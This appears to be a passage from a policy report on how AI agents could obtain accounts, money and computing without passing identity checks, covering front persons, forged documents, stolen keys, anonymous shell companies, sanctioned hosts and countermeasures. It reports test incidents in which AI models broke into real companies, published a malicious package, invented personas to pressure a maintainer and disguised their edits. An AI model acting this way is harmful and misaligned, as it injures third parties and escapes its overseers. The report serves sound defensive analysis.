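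AI systems may also become better recruiters than humans. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because people gave real money, the donation result is stronger evidence than a survey in which people only report a change of opinion.

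The donation result is still weak evidence about recruiting for crime. A donation is legal, and the donor risks only the sum given. A front person may risk prison and has to keep cooperating for months, while banks and police warn against such offers. An AI may be no better than a human at persuading someone who firmly objects to fraud. The threefold advantage over canvassers is therefore no basis for predicting how many people would lend an agent their bank accounts.

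Recruiters may have more trouble identifying people who will do the job and keep quiet than persuading people to take part. The RentAHuman listing related to the $60-an-hour impersonation job drew 72 applicants with an ordinary written advertisement. An AI system could talk to all 72 at once, but each conversation would give one more person the chance to report it.

The agent also has to trust the front person. The bank treats the front person as the account's owner, so they can keep the money, and the agent cannot sue them or report a theft without revealing the arrangement. The agent could limit its losses by moving money out quickly or by using several front people with small balances, but it would have to pay each additional person, and each could give evidence to investigators.

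## Stolen and forged identities

A front person can keep an agent's money or tell investigators about the agent. An agent avoids both risks if it uses a stolen or invented identity instead.

Identity checks can fail in three ways. In a forgery, the applicant passes the check with false or stolen details. In a takeover, an outsider uses an account whose real owner passed the check earlier. In a seizure, an intruder breaks into a computer and uses it without applying for anything, so no check takes place. A stricter check at sign-up can prevent forgery but does little about the other two.

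### Forged documents and faces

In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, warned banks about deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, video or sound made with AI. Since 2023 FinCEN had received a growing number of reports of suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents. Criminals had altered or generated photographs for driving licences and passports and combined them with stolen or invented personal details. Some had used these identities to open accounts that received money from other frauds.

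Forged documents can be cheap. In February 2024, a journalist at the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a picture of a fake British passport, from a website that sold such pictures for $15. One success at one exchange is little evidence of how often such pictures work. FinCEN's reports don't establish the success rate either, because banks can report only the forgeries they notice, and a rise in reports may reflect better detection as well as more fraud.

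Criminals were misusing identities on a large scale before deepfakes became common. FinCEN linked 1.6 million of the reports it received in 2021, covering $212 billion of suspicious activity, to some misuse of identity. *AI-driven disinformation* cites the Federal Reserve as putting 2023 losses from synthetic identity fraud at $35 billion. A synthetic identity is an invented person built from real and made-up details, and is hard to detect because some of those details match official records.

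In July 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its digital identity guidelines to cover forged images and video. The guidelines are written for federal agencies' online services, so banks and cloud companies are not required to follow them, although many firms follow NIST guidelines voluntarily.

### What AI models managed in tests

In most of these frauds, a human used AI as a tool. AISI has tested whether a model could do the work by itself. Its RepliBench suite has 20 tasks that measure skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing KYC checks for financial services and buying cloud computing. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had a success rate above 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

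The improvement is large, but it doesn't measure how well models pass identity checks. The 11 tasks cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there, and AISI does not say whether any task involves a KYC check. The paper that introduced RepliBench in April 2025 found that models still struggled with KYC checks. In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, the five leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access. If the same were true outside the tests, identity checks would be a smaller obstacle than the technical work that follows them.

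AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without being detected. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). That would still be a serious problem if the agent could try repeatedly or many copies could try at once.

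### Agents that opened their own accounts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests in which they were supposed to attack simulated targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In one of these tests, a model called Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It could not find a free phone number, and it tried several ways to get money to buy one but failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that it could use, opened the account and published the package.

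The phone number requirement kept the agent out for a while, but it eventually got in through a more permissive supplier. Nobody asked for a passport or a legal name, so the incident is not evidence that Mythos 5 could have opened a bank account.

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

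In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who has to approve changes, but the maintainer refused. After somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

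GitHub does not normally check a new user's legal identity, so these invented people only had to convince the maintainer. They failed, but according to AISI, in several cases they nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

Neither incident shows how often agents would do this elsewhere. The models were working on hacking challenges without the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation. AISI is unsure how far the agents in its exercise recognised that they were dealing with real people. All these agents also acted for a known organisation that could apologise, notify the victims and switch them off.

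### The price of a verified phone number

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone before they open an account. Grey-market vendors hold thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers, and sell the use of a number for a single code. The price is usually less than a dollar, but Mythos 5 could not raise the money to pay it.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices for more than 500 platforms in almost every country. In December 2025, its creators published an analysis of data from July 2024 to July 2025 in the journal *Science*. They had identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

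The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index uses a script to collect each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform, according to its *Methodology*. It then averages the prices, weighting each one by stock. If vendors offered 900 verifications at $0.10 and 100 at $1.00, for example, the index would show $0.19. The result therefore depends on how much stock vendors claim to have.

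The next table combines the university's average prices with the Indonesian figure from Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The last column shows whether people generally have to identify themselves to get a SIM card.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Identity required for a SIM card |
|---|---:|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Yes |
| Australia | $3.24 | Yes |
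| United States | $0.26 | No |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | No |
| Indonesia | $0.10 or less | Yes |
| Russia | $0.08 | Yes |

The agent that earned $200 in a week from blog posts could have bought about 2,500 verifications at the Russian price, or 40 at the Japanese price.

Prices also differ by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told Reuters that messaging apps may cost more because they vet new accounts more strictly. Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

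A cheap verification does not always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. A buyer charged for failures would pay for almost five attempts per account at the first vendor and just over one at the second. The university attributes much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Samuel Woolley, an academic who reviewed the paper, told Reuters that its method of measuring cost was sound. One vendor objected to the term "grey market", saying that its business was legal and its customers included software testers and people protecting their privacy.

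The index also covers cloud providers, online banks and crypto exchanges, but it lists prices only for the text-message step. A bank would still ask for an identity document and often a face check. The RentAHuman advertisement offered $150 for each verified financial account, nearly 600 times the American price of a phone verification. This gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the check adds, but it is only one advertised price, and it also pays for a willing person's help.

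### SIM registration and higher prices

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, and suggest that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. The table only partly supports this. Japan and Australia both require registration, but so do Russia and Indonesia, where prices are as low as in the United Kingdom, where anyone can buy a SIM card without giving a name.

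Registration is also too common to explain why two countries stand out. About 160 governments require it, and almost 20 of them also require a fingerprint or a facial scan, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*. TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security* lists Bangladesh, China, Nigeria, Pakistan and Thailand among those that require biometrics. Six countries are too few to test whether registration raises prices. A proper test would compare prices across all these countries, accounting for SIM card costs and how strictly each government enforces its rule. Registration may raise prices only where shops apply it seriously or SIM cards are already expensive.

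Vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but they continued to sell numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that many vendors rely on. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, plans to introduce new rules on scam messages when the ban takes effect. The ban may make British numbers scarcer, but an agent could still buy a foreign number for any platform that accepts one.

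Platforms may have more influence than governments, because they decide which numbers to accept. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study of Google accounts, examined 4,695 accounts bought from criminals and a random sample of 300,000 others. According to slides for the study, phone-verified accounts sold for 10 to 100 times the price of unverified ones. Criminals then found free internet phone services that supplied numbers in bulk, and the price fell by 30% to 40% until Google penalised verifications from those services. The phone check's effectiveness depended largely on how easily criminals could get numbers that Google would accept.

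### Using an account that has already passed

An intruder who takes over an existing account needs no forged documents, because the supplier already has genuine ones on file. In March 2026 human attackers stole an access key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The key let software use an AI developer's public models and charge the usage to METR's account. METR (2026) disclosed that the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which the developer had given METR for free.

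The stolen key was on a cloud server that a METR researcher had personally set up to run AI agents. A flaw in the researcher's application had silently disabled its login page, which exposed the server to the internet for several days. Whoever used the key did not have to pass an identity check, because the developer had already approved METR as a customer and the requests carried a valid key.

METR gives several reasons why it did not notice sooner. Its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and produce many misleading error messages, so heavy use did not look strange. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the developer had rejected for exceeding its rate limits. There was also no bill to query, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

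The attackers used about $200,000 worth of credits a week, a very large amount by the standards of the agents discussed so far. Renting 74 eight-chip servers would cost roughly the same. Credits for a hosted model cannot pay for servers, but an agent with such a key would need only a cheap server to run its own program and store its notes.

In May 2026, attackers repeatedly probed METR's public systems, using agents heavily to look for weaknesses. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models. METR found no evidence that they reached any non-public data.

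AI agents can also take over existing accounts. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, as the opening section described, so to that extent Hugging Face's systems treated them as known users. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, describes a test in May in which Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems, in one case apparently by guessing passwords.

Agents can also use accounts that other agents created. In the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. If agents shared an account that had passed a full identity check in this way, one forgery or one front person could serve many agents, and the supplier would see only one customer.

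### Seizing computers without opening an account

Some intruders do not need an account. In four of Anthropic's test runs, its model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued the attack even after noting in its written reasoning that the company was real. In a different test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

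The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them was a scanner that a security company used to examine new software. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. An account opened with only an email address had therefore led to access at a business where the agent had no account.

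The victims' ordinary security did not expose the intruders quickly. Some of the incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic informed the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic says that its models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so the break-ins did not require an exceptional attacker.

None of these models copied itself to the computers it had entered, and most of those computers would probably have been too small to run a large model. But they could run the rest of an agent, which could reach a hosted model through a stolen key. An agent with both such a computer and a stolen key could operate without passing an identity check or paying a bill.

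Checks at the point of sale cannot stop this, and they may make theft more attractive, since each supplier that refuses an agent leaves it with fewer lawful ways to get the same service. The checks are still worth keeping because they stop agents that lack the skill to break in, but suppliers also have to watch what happens after they open an account.

### Repeating the identity check

Misuse can begin long after sign-up. For a report to Ofcom, the Integrity Institute interviewed people who had worked against abuse at large online services. It found that advertising fraud can arise at many stages, from creating and verifying an account to delivering the advertisement. Services can respond by checking the customer again, either on a schedule or when something changes, such as the device, the payment details or the amount of use.

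Rechecking identity documents can reveal forgeries that the first check missed. FinCEN noted in its 2024 alert that banks had often detected deepfaked documents by reviewing again what customers had submitted to open their accounts. Detection software improves, so a forgery that passed two years ago may fail now. But if the supplier repeats the same test with the same software, the same forgery will probably pass again, and a front person can return for each new check.

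Repeated checks are less effective against stolen keys. If a provider checked its customers every 30 days, a check would have had a 70% chance of falling within the three weeks of the METR theft. METR would have passed, because it was a real organisation whose staff could have shown their documents, and the check would not have revealed that somebody else was using the key.

The provider could instead ask for proof of identity whenever someone uses the account. That might be tolerable for a large bank transfer, but it would defeat the purpose of a key that lets a company's software run unattended overnight.

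### Keys that cannot leave a device

Another response is to make credentials harder to steal. A device-bound key is a secret number that a chip inside a phone, computer or security token creates and never releases. When the user logs in, the website sends a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key that it stored at registration. A thief cannot log in from another machine by copying a password or a file. The highest of the three levels of login security in NIST's guidelines requires a key that cannot be exported.

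These keys would prevent many takeovers, but they identify a device, not whoever is using it. An agent that opened an account with a forged identity could register its own device. An agent already running on the customer's computer might be able to use the key without copying it. In the METR case, the attackers had also given themselves lasting access to the exposed server, so they might have been able to send requests from there even if they had been unable to copy the key.

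Account recovery is another weakness, because suppliers have to let customers back in when they lose their phones. If a supplier checks identity by asking for a picture of a document, anyone with a good enough forgery can replace the real owner's key.

Many systems also issue a temporary pass, called a token, once a user or program has logged in. Suppliers can make tokens expire quickly, or make each one valid for a single service so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an unofficial technical analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, points out that limiting tokens to one service does not stop an intruder who has permission to request new ones. It also does not stop an intruder who has stolen the key that signs them.

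### Watching how customers use the service

Monitoring can work even if the supplier doesn't know who the customer is. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. AISI discovered the misconduct in its exercise because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. AISI has since decided to monitor such tests as they run.

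After the theft, METR added spending alerts where possible, shortened the life of its credentials and began watching for unusual use of its keys. A hard spending limit would have helped more than an alert that staff might overlook. If the stolen key had stopped working after $1,000 of use a day, the attackers could have taken at most $21,000 in three weeks. But METR would have had to raise the limit for its own large tests, and the attackers could have taken more on those days.

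Social media platforms have monitored accounts for years, with mixed results. WhatsApp told Reuters that it uses "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers to screen users. In a 2024 experiment by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts, and X was credited with good progress for removing half of those identified. If an agent has several accounts with a supplier and the supplier finds half of them, the agent will be inconvenienced but can carry on with the rest.

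A supplier that makes its alarms too sensitive will cut off legitimate customers, many of whom now use agents that also work through the night and make requests in bursts. But with looser alarms, a thief who takes small amounts can avoid detection. An agent that took $2,700 worth of credits a week, enough to rent one eight-chip server, would use less than 1.4% of what METR's attackers took. That would probably stand out within days on a small firm's account, but might never trigger an alert on an account as busy and irregular as METR's.

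## Permissive jurisdictions and anonymous companies

An agent that cannot borrow or forge an identity can look for a supplier that does not ask for one. It may find such a supplier in a permissive jurisdiction, a country whose rules or weak enforcement let suppliers serve customers without identifying them.

### When one lax supplier is enough

If 99 out of 100 firms selling a service require a passport, a customer who has to visit a local office will probably be asked for one, but a customer who can write to all 100 will find the firm that doesn't ask. The other firms' checks only make that search longer.

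Using a permissive jurisdiction works only if the customer can use the service from a distance and other businesses accept what it supplies. It works well for company formation, because a company from one country can sign contracts in most others. It also works well for domain names and ordinary servers. It works less well for bank accounts, since a small foreign bank usually needs an account at a larger bank (a correspondent account) to send dollars, and the larger bank can close that account. It works least well for advanced chips, because few companies make them and the US rule of November 2026 also applies to foreign data centres.

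### The Global Shell Games experiment

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured how long it takes to find a firm that will set up an anonymous company. Around 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for others. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their business confidential. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

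Under the FATF's standards, authorities must be able to find a company's beneficial owner. The researchers therefore counted a reply as compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no documents at all.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email to firms at random. In the control version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other versions changed the consultant's background or added a sentence about the rules. The table gives the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of emails a customer would have to send to get one offer of a company without showing any document.

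| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Mentions the FATF's identification rule | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties (from the FATF, or from the tax authority in the US) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Consultant on government contracts from a highly corrupt country | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Consultant to Muslim charities from a country associated with terrorism | 18.5 | 17.4 |
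| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 16.6 | Not tested |

The customer who looked like a corruption risk got an offer about as easily as the Danish customer. Firms were warier of the customer who looked like a possible terrorist, and American firms took more notice of their own tax authority than foreign firms did of the FATF. When the customer offered extra money, requests for certified documents fell from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%, which the report's summary overstates as a precipitous fall. Offers that required no documents also became rarer, though not significantly so in statistical terms, so offering extra money helped the customer little.

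Anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries. To be offered one, a customer needed an average of 25.2 emails in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A later paper from the same project puts the OECD figure at about 10, which doesn't change the ranking. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues credit regulation, because several countries that regulate firms that set up companies had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not license such firms at all. In the US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents.

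About half of the international emails and 77% of the American ones got no answer. To test whether silence was a polite way to turn away suspicious customers, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too.

The researchers never bought a company in the experiment, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. But the results probably understate what an agent could get, because many firms asked only for an uncertified copy. In the international control group, 8.7% of emails led to an offer without documents and another 16.5% to a request for weaker proof. An agent with a convincing picture of a passport could have tried both kinds of firm, which were about one in four of those it wrote to.

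Differences between countries also matter less for an AI agent than for a person who has to write each email. If 8.4% of firms offer an anonymous company, as in the international sample, and each firm decides independently, 50 emails give a 99% chance of at least one offer. At the tax havens' average rate, 100 emails give a 98% chance. Such a search would be certain to fail only in a country where every firm refuses, and the agent could then write to firms elsewhere.

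### Ten years later, and at the banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails leading to an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The firms in the two rounds differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real. But there was no sign of improvement after a decade in which many countries tightened their laws.

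The same paper compares each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with how its firms behaved in the first experiment. Firms under stricter laws tended to behave better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. US firms were a notable exception, behaving much worse than the country's laws would suggest. Firms in tax havens may care more about the rules themselves. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found that these firms, unlike those elsewhere, responded to a mention of international law.

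*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks scrutinized risky companies barely more than others. Closer scrutiny could in principle make up for careless formation firms, because a company is of limited use without a bank account. The researchers formed 12 real companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies came from places known for secrecy, corruption or terrorist financing, and the comparison companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and unanswered requests, but the other risks made little difference, as did the company's stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

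ICIJ reports that about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Those institutions might have accepted an employee's passport, in which case an AI agent's front person would not have had to claim to own the company.

Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines instead of weighing risk against reward. An agent could prepare for a routine by learning what the bank asks in one application and reusing the answers in the next. It would still have to find a bank that replies. *Behavioural Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that about 75% of the banks ignored even an innocuous question sent before the experiment. If that rate held for all 5,000 banks, around 1,250 would have answered.

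### How a company stands between an agent and a check

A company can be a customer, and its registration provides most of the details needed to apply for an account. A cloud provider or domain registrar that checks only whether the company exists will find a genuine entry in a public register. One that also asks who owns the company may be given the name of another company abroad, and then has to check a second register, which may not be public.

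The AI agent does not have to wait for a new company, because formation agents also sell existing ones. Some formation agents set up more than 1,000 British companies and partnerships a month through software that files directly with the register, according to the *Economic Crime Supervision Handbook* of HMRC, the British tax authority.

A company's records usually have to name someone as a director or owner, but that person can be a nominee. Even an accurate entry may reveal little. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* describes a British company, Lemixton, that listed one woman as the person in control from 2018 until the day in December 2025 when reporters asked about her. The company later filed a correction, backdated to 2018, saying that a trust owned it. It is still unclear who benefits from the trust.

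### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an American company may not need any people to own or run it. A limited liability company (LLC) belongs to its members, who can set almost any rules for it in a private contract called an operating agreement. In his scheme, a person sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The person then withdraws, leaving a company with no members. The software could use the LLC to own property, sign contracts and sue. Bayern (2019) writes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this would give the software legal personhood or "a very close surrogate of it".

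Lawyers have objected that many states dissolve an LLC that stays without members for a set period, often 90 days. To avoid this, Bayern has a second design in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, but no human is a member of either. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, considers the version with no members unworkable but accepts that software could effectively control an LLC.

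A court might still refuse to recognise either design. Bayern concedes in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) that in law "everything is subject to dispute". He also argues that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies because so many jurisdictions are available. One state with a suitable law would be enough, since other states generally recognise its companies. Scholars writing for the news site Technical.ly say some states already allow an LLC with no members in certain cases, such as when all its members have died.

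The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* (2025) reports that by June 2025, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had passed laws for companies governed by programs on a blockchain. But Wyoming's law assumes that humans hold the voting tokens, according to the Institute for Autonomous Companies' page *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*. The same page raises a practical objection to ownerless companies in general: someone has to sign the formation papers, and someone has to act as registered agent, the person or firm that receives legal documents for the company. Many firms act as registered agents for an annual fee. If the firm resigned and nobody replaced it, the state could eventually dissolve the company.

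There seems to be no public example of anyone leaving an LLC to software in this way. A case could go unnoticed, since some states, including Delaware, do not publish the names of an LLC's members.

Bayern's design would also not get an agent through an American bank's identity check, because the LLC would have nobody in charge for the bank to identify. The company could still rent a server from a provider that asks only for a company name and payment. Investigators who looked into the company would find a founder who had left it.

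### The United States stops asking who owns its companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to show the Treasury who owned or controlled small American companies. Most had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, with an image of each owner's identity document. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN made permanent the reporting exemption that American companies had had since March 2025 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026).

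Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, and they can leave out American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Companies formed in the United States are exempt, including a Delaware LLC set up by a foreigner.

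*FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the rule removes a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising our national security". The burden fell on every small company, while criminals could have lied or named a front person because FinCEN did not verify the reports. Banks still have to ask their business customers about ownership.

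However, a false report would have been a federal offence, which might have deterred some front people, and a true one would have given investigators a name even when the company had no bank account. An agent that paid for everything in stablecoins could use a company without a bank account, and the state's records might lead only to a formation firm. In Global Shell Games, American formation firms were among the most willing to sell a company to an unidentified customer, which makes the exemption harder to defend. Deleting the data also means a later government would have to collect it all again.

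### The United Kingdom starts checking directors

The British company register used to accept almost any details. Findley and colleagues mention an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to verify their identity. Those already registered had to do so over the following year.

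Each person proves their identity once, to the company register (Companies House) or to an authorised agent such as an accountant. They then receive a personal code to use for every company they direct or control, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). The code may be the most useful part of the reform for investigators because, although a front person can still direct 300 companies, it links all of them to one verified individual.

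By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the Companies House identity requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House says better detection prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. Neither figure measures how many criminals gave up, paid a front person or formed a company in another country.

The penalties have been light so far. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the first three directors convicted received fines of between £80 and £307. Two had verified their identities late, and the third had let an unverified colleague act as a director. These cases may persuade slow directors to comply, but they don't show whether the law works against someone who is hiding.

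Enforcement is hardest against directors who are abroad. About 900,000 British companies have no director in the country, and these are 17 times as likely as other British companies to show signs of fraud, according to Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show* (2025). Those signs are not proof of fraud. A British court would have difficulty fining any of these companies' directors. New Zealand deals with this problem by requiring companies to have a director whom its courts can reach, and the British rules have no similar requirement.

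The authorised agents are another possible weakness, because here too a supplier checks its own customers. By the end of March 2026 they had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of those with a code. Companies House listed 74 agents as suspended and 56 as no longer registered. The government also planned to check the identity of people who file documents for companies, but has postponed this until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026).

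To form a British company, an agent without a principal would now need a verified human or a forgery good enough to pass the identity check. It could still form a company in an American state that doesn't require identity checks.

### The FATF's lists

The FATF tries to get permissive countries to tighten their controls by naming them publicly. Its grey list contains countries that have agreed to correct weaknesses in their controls, and its black list contains those it considers most dangerous. Myanmar joined North Korea and Iran on the black list in October 2022. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, which makes payments slower and more expensive for the whole economy. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

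Governments have good reason to get off the FATF's grey list, and most eventually do, but their suppliers may not change as much as their laws. Panama left the list in 2016, returned in 2019 and left again in 2023. According to Findley and colleagues, the FATF's executive secretary said in 2019 that the preventive measures it expects of banks had "a 100% failure rate" because banks were ticking boxes.

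Pressure from the FATF may explain why tax havens did so well in the shell-company experiments. The same pressure has not worked on the United States, which helped to found the FATF and has never been on either list. The lists also concern finance, so a country can have well-supervised banks and still have hosting companies that accept any paying customer.

### Sanctions on hosts that ignore complaints

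Some hosting companies, which criminals call bulletproof hosts, advertise that they will not act on complaints or legal demands about their customers. An agent that used one would avoid the identity check, and its server would keep running after victims complained.

Governments that cannot order such a host to close have tried to cut it off from its suppliers and customers. American sanctions freeze any property the host has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the host. In February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, for helping ransomware gangs such as LockBit. At the start of July it sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host (The Hacker News, 2025).

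Within three weeks, on 20 July, Aeza began moving blocks of its internet addresses to a network operated by Hypercore, according to the security firm Silent Push (2025). Because the addresses moved with the business, many customers may not have had to do anything. SecurityWeek reports that Aeza also acquired a new director. The United States and the United Kingdom sanctioned Hypercore and the director on 19 November, the day after British identity checks became mandatory. Hypercore, a British company, had by then operated as a front for about four months.

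Criminals used the services of Media Land, a Russian host, to attack businesses in the United States and allied countries, according to The Record. On the day Media Land was sanctioned, the Treasury also named three of its leaders and three sister companies, according to Willkie (2025), a law firm. This makes it harder for the group to operate under its existing company names, but it does not prevent the owners from registering a new one. It seems unclear from public reports what happened to Media Land afterwards.

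The European Union had a similar experience with Stark Industries, a host it sanctioned in May 2025. Most of Stark's assets went to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). Employees of MIRhosting, an established host that had worked with Stark, appeared to be managing the new business. MIRhosting's head had earlier said that Stark was just one of many clients.

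Seizing machines interrupts the service more directly than sanctions do. Dutch police took 127 of Zservers' machines in Amsterdam offline the day after the sanctions. Police can seize only machines within their reach, and the customers may have had copies elsewhere.

Sanctions might hurt an agent more than these cases suggest if it runs a large model. The reports describe hosts for ransomware and propaganda, which need only ordinary servers, while large models need advanced chips, and a Russian company cannot legally buy American ones. An agent could keep its program and notes with such a host, but it would probably have to access a large model elsewhere.

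### Cutting off Huione

Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, combined payment services with an online marketplace where launderers and sellers of stolen data advertised to scammers. An agent could have used Huione to move money and to find people willing to lend their accounts. In May 2025 FinCEN declared Huione a primary money laundering concern, alleging that it had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. FinCEN proposed barring American banks from keeping correspondent accounts that Huione could use, directly or through another bank, and finalized the ban in October.

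The marketplace had closed long before that, when Telegram, the messaging service it ran on, removed its channels about two weeks after FinCEN's proposal. Much of the trade then moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival on Telegram in which Huione had already bought a 30% stake. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis firm, reported in January 2026 that Tudou also appeared to be winding down, after handling about $12 billion in total.

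Telegram removed Huione in a day, while American regulators took five months to cut it off from the banks, but Telegram left Huione's successor open for months. Huione had also prepared for losing access to its usual money by issuing its own dollar stablecoin in 2024, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. Tether and Circle could not have frozen an AI agent's holdings of that coin, but the agent would have depended on Huione to exchange them for dollars.

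## Credentials and registration for AI agents

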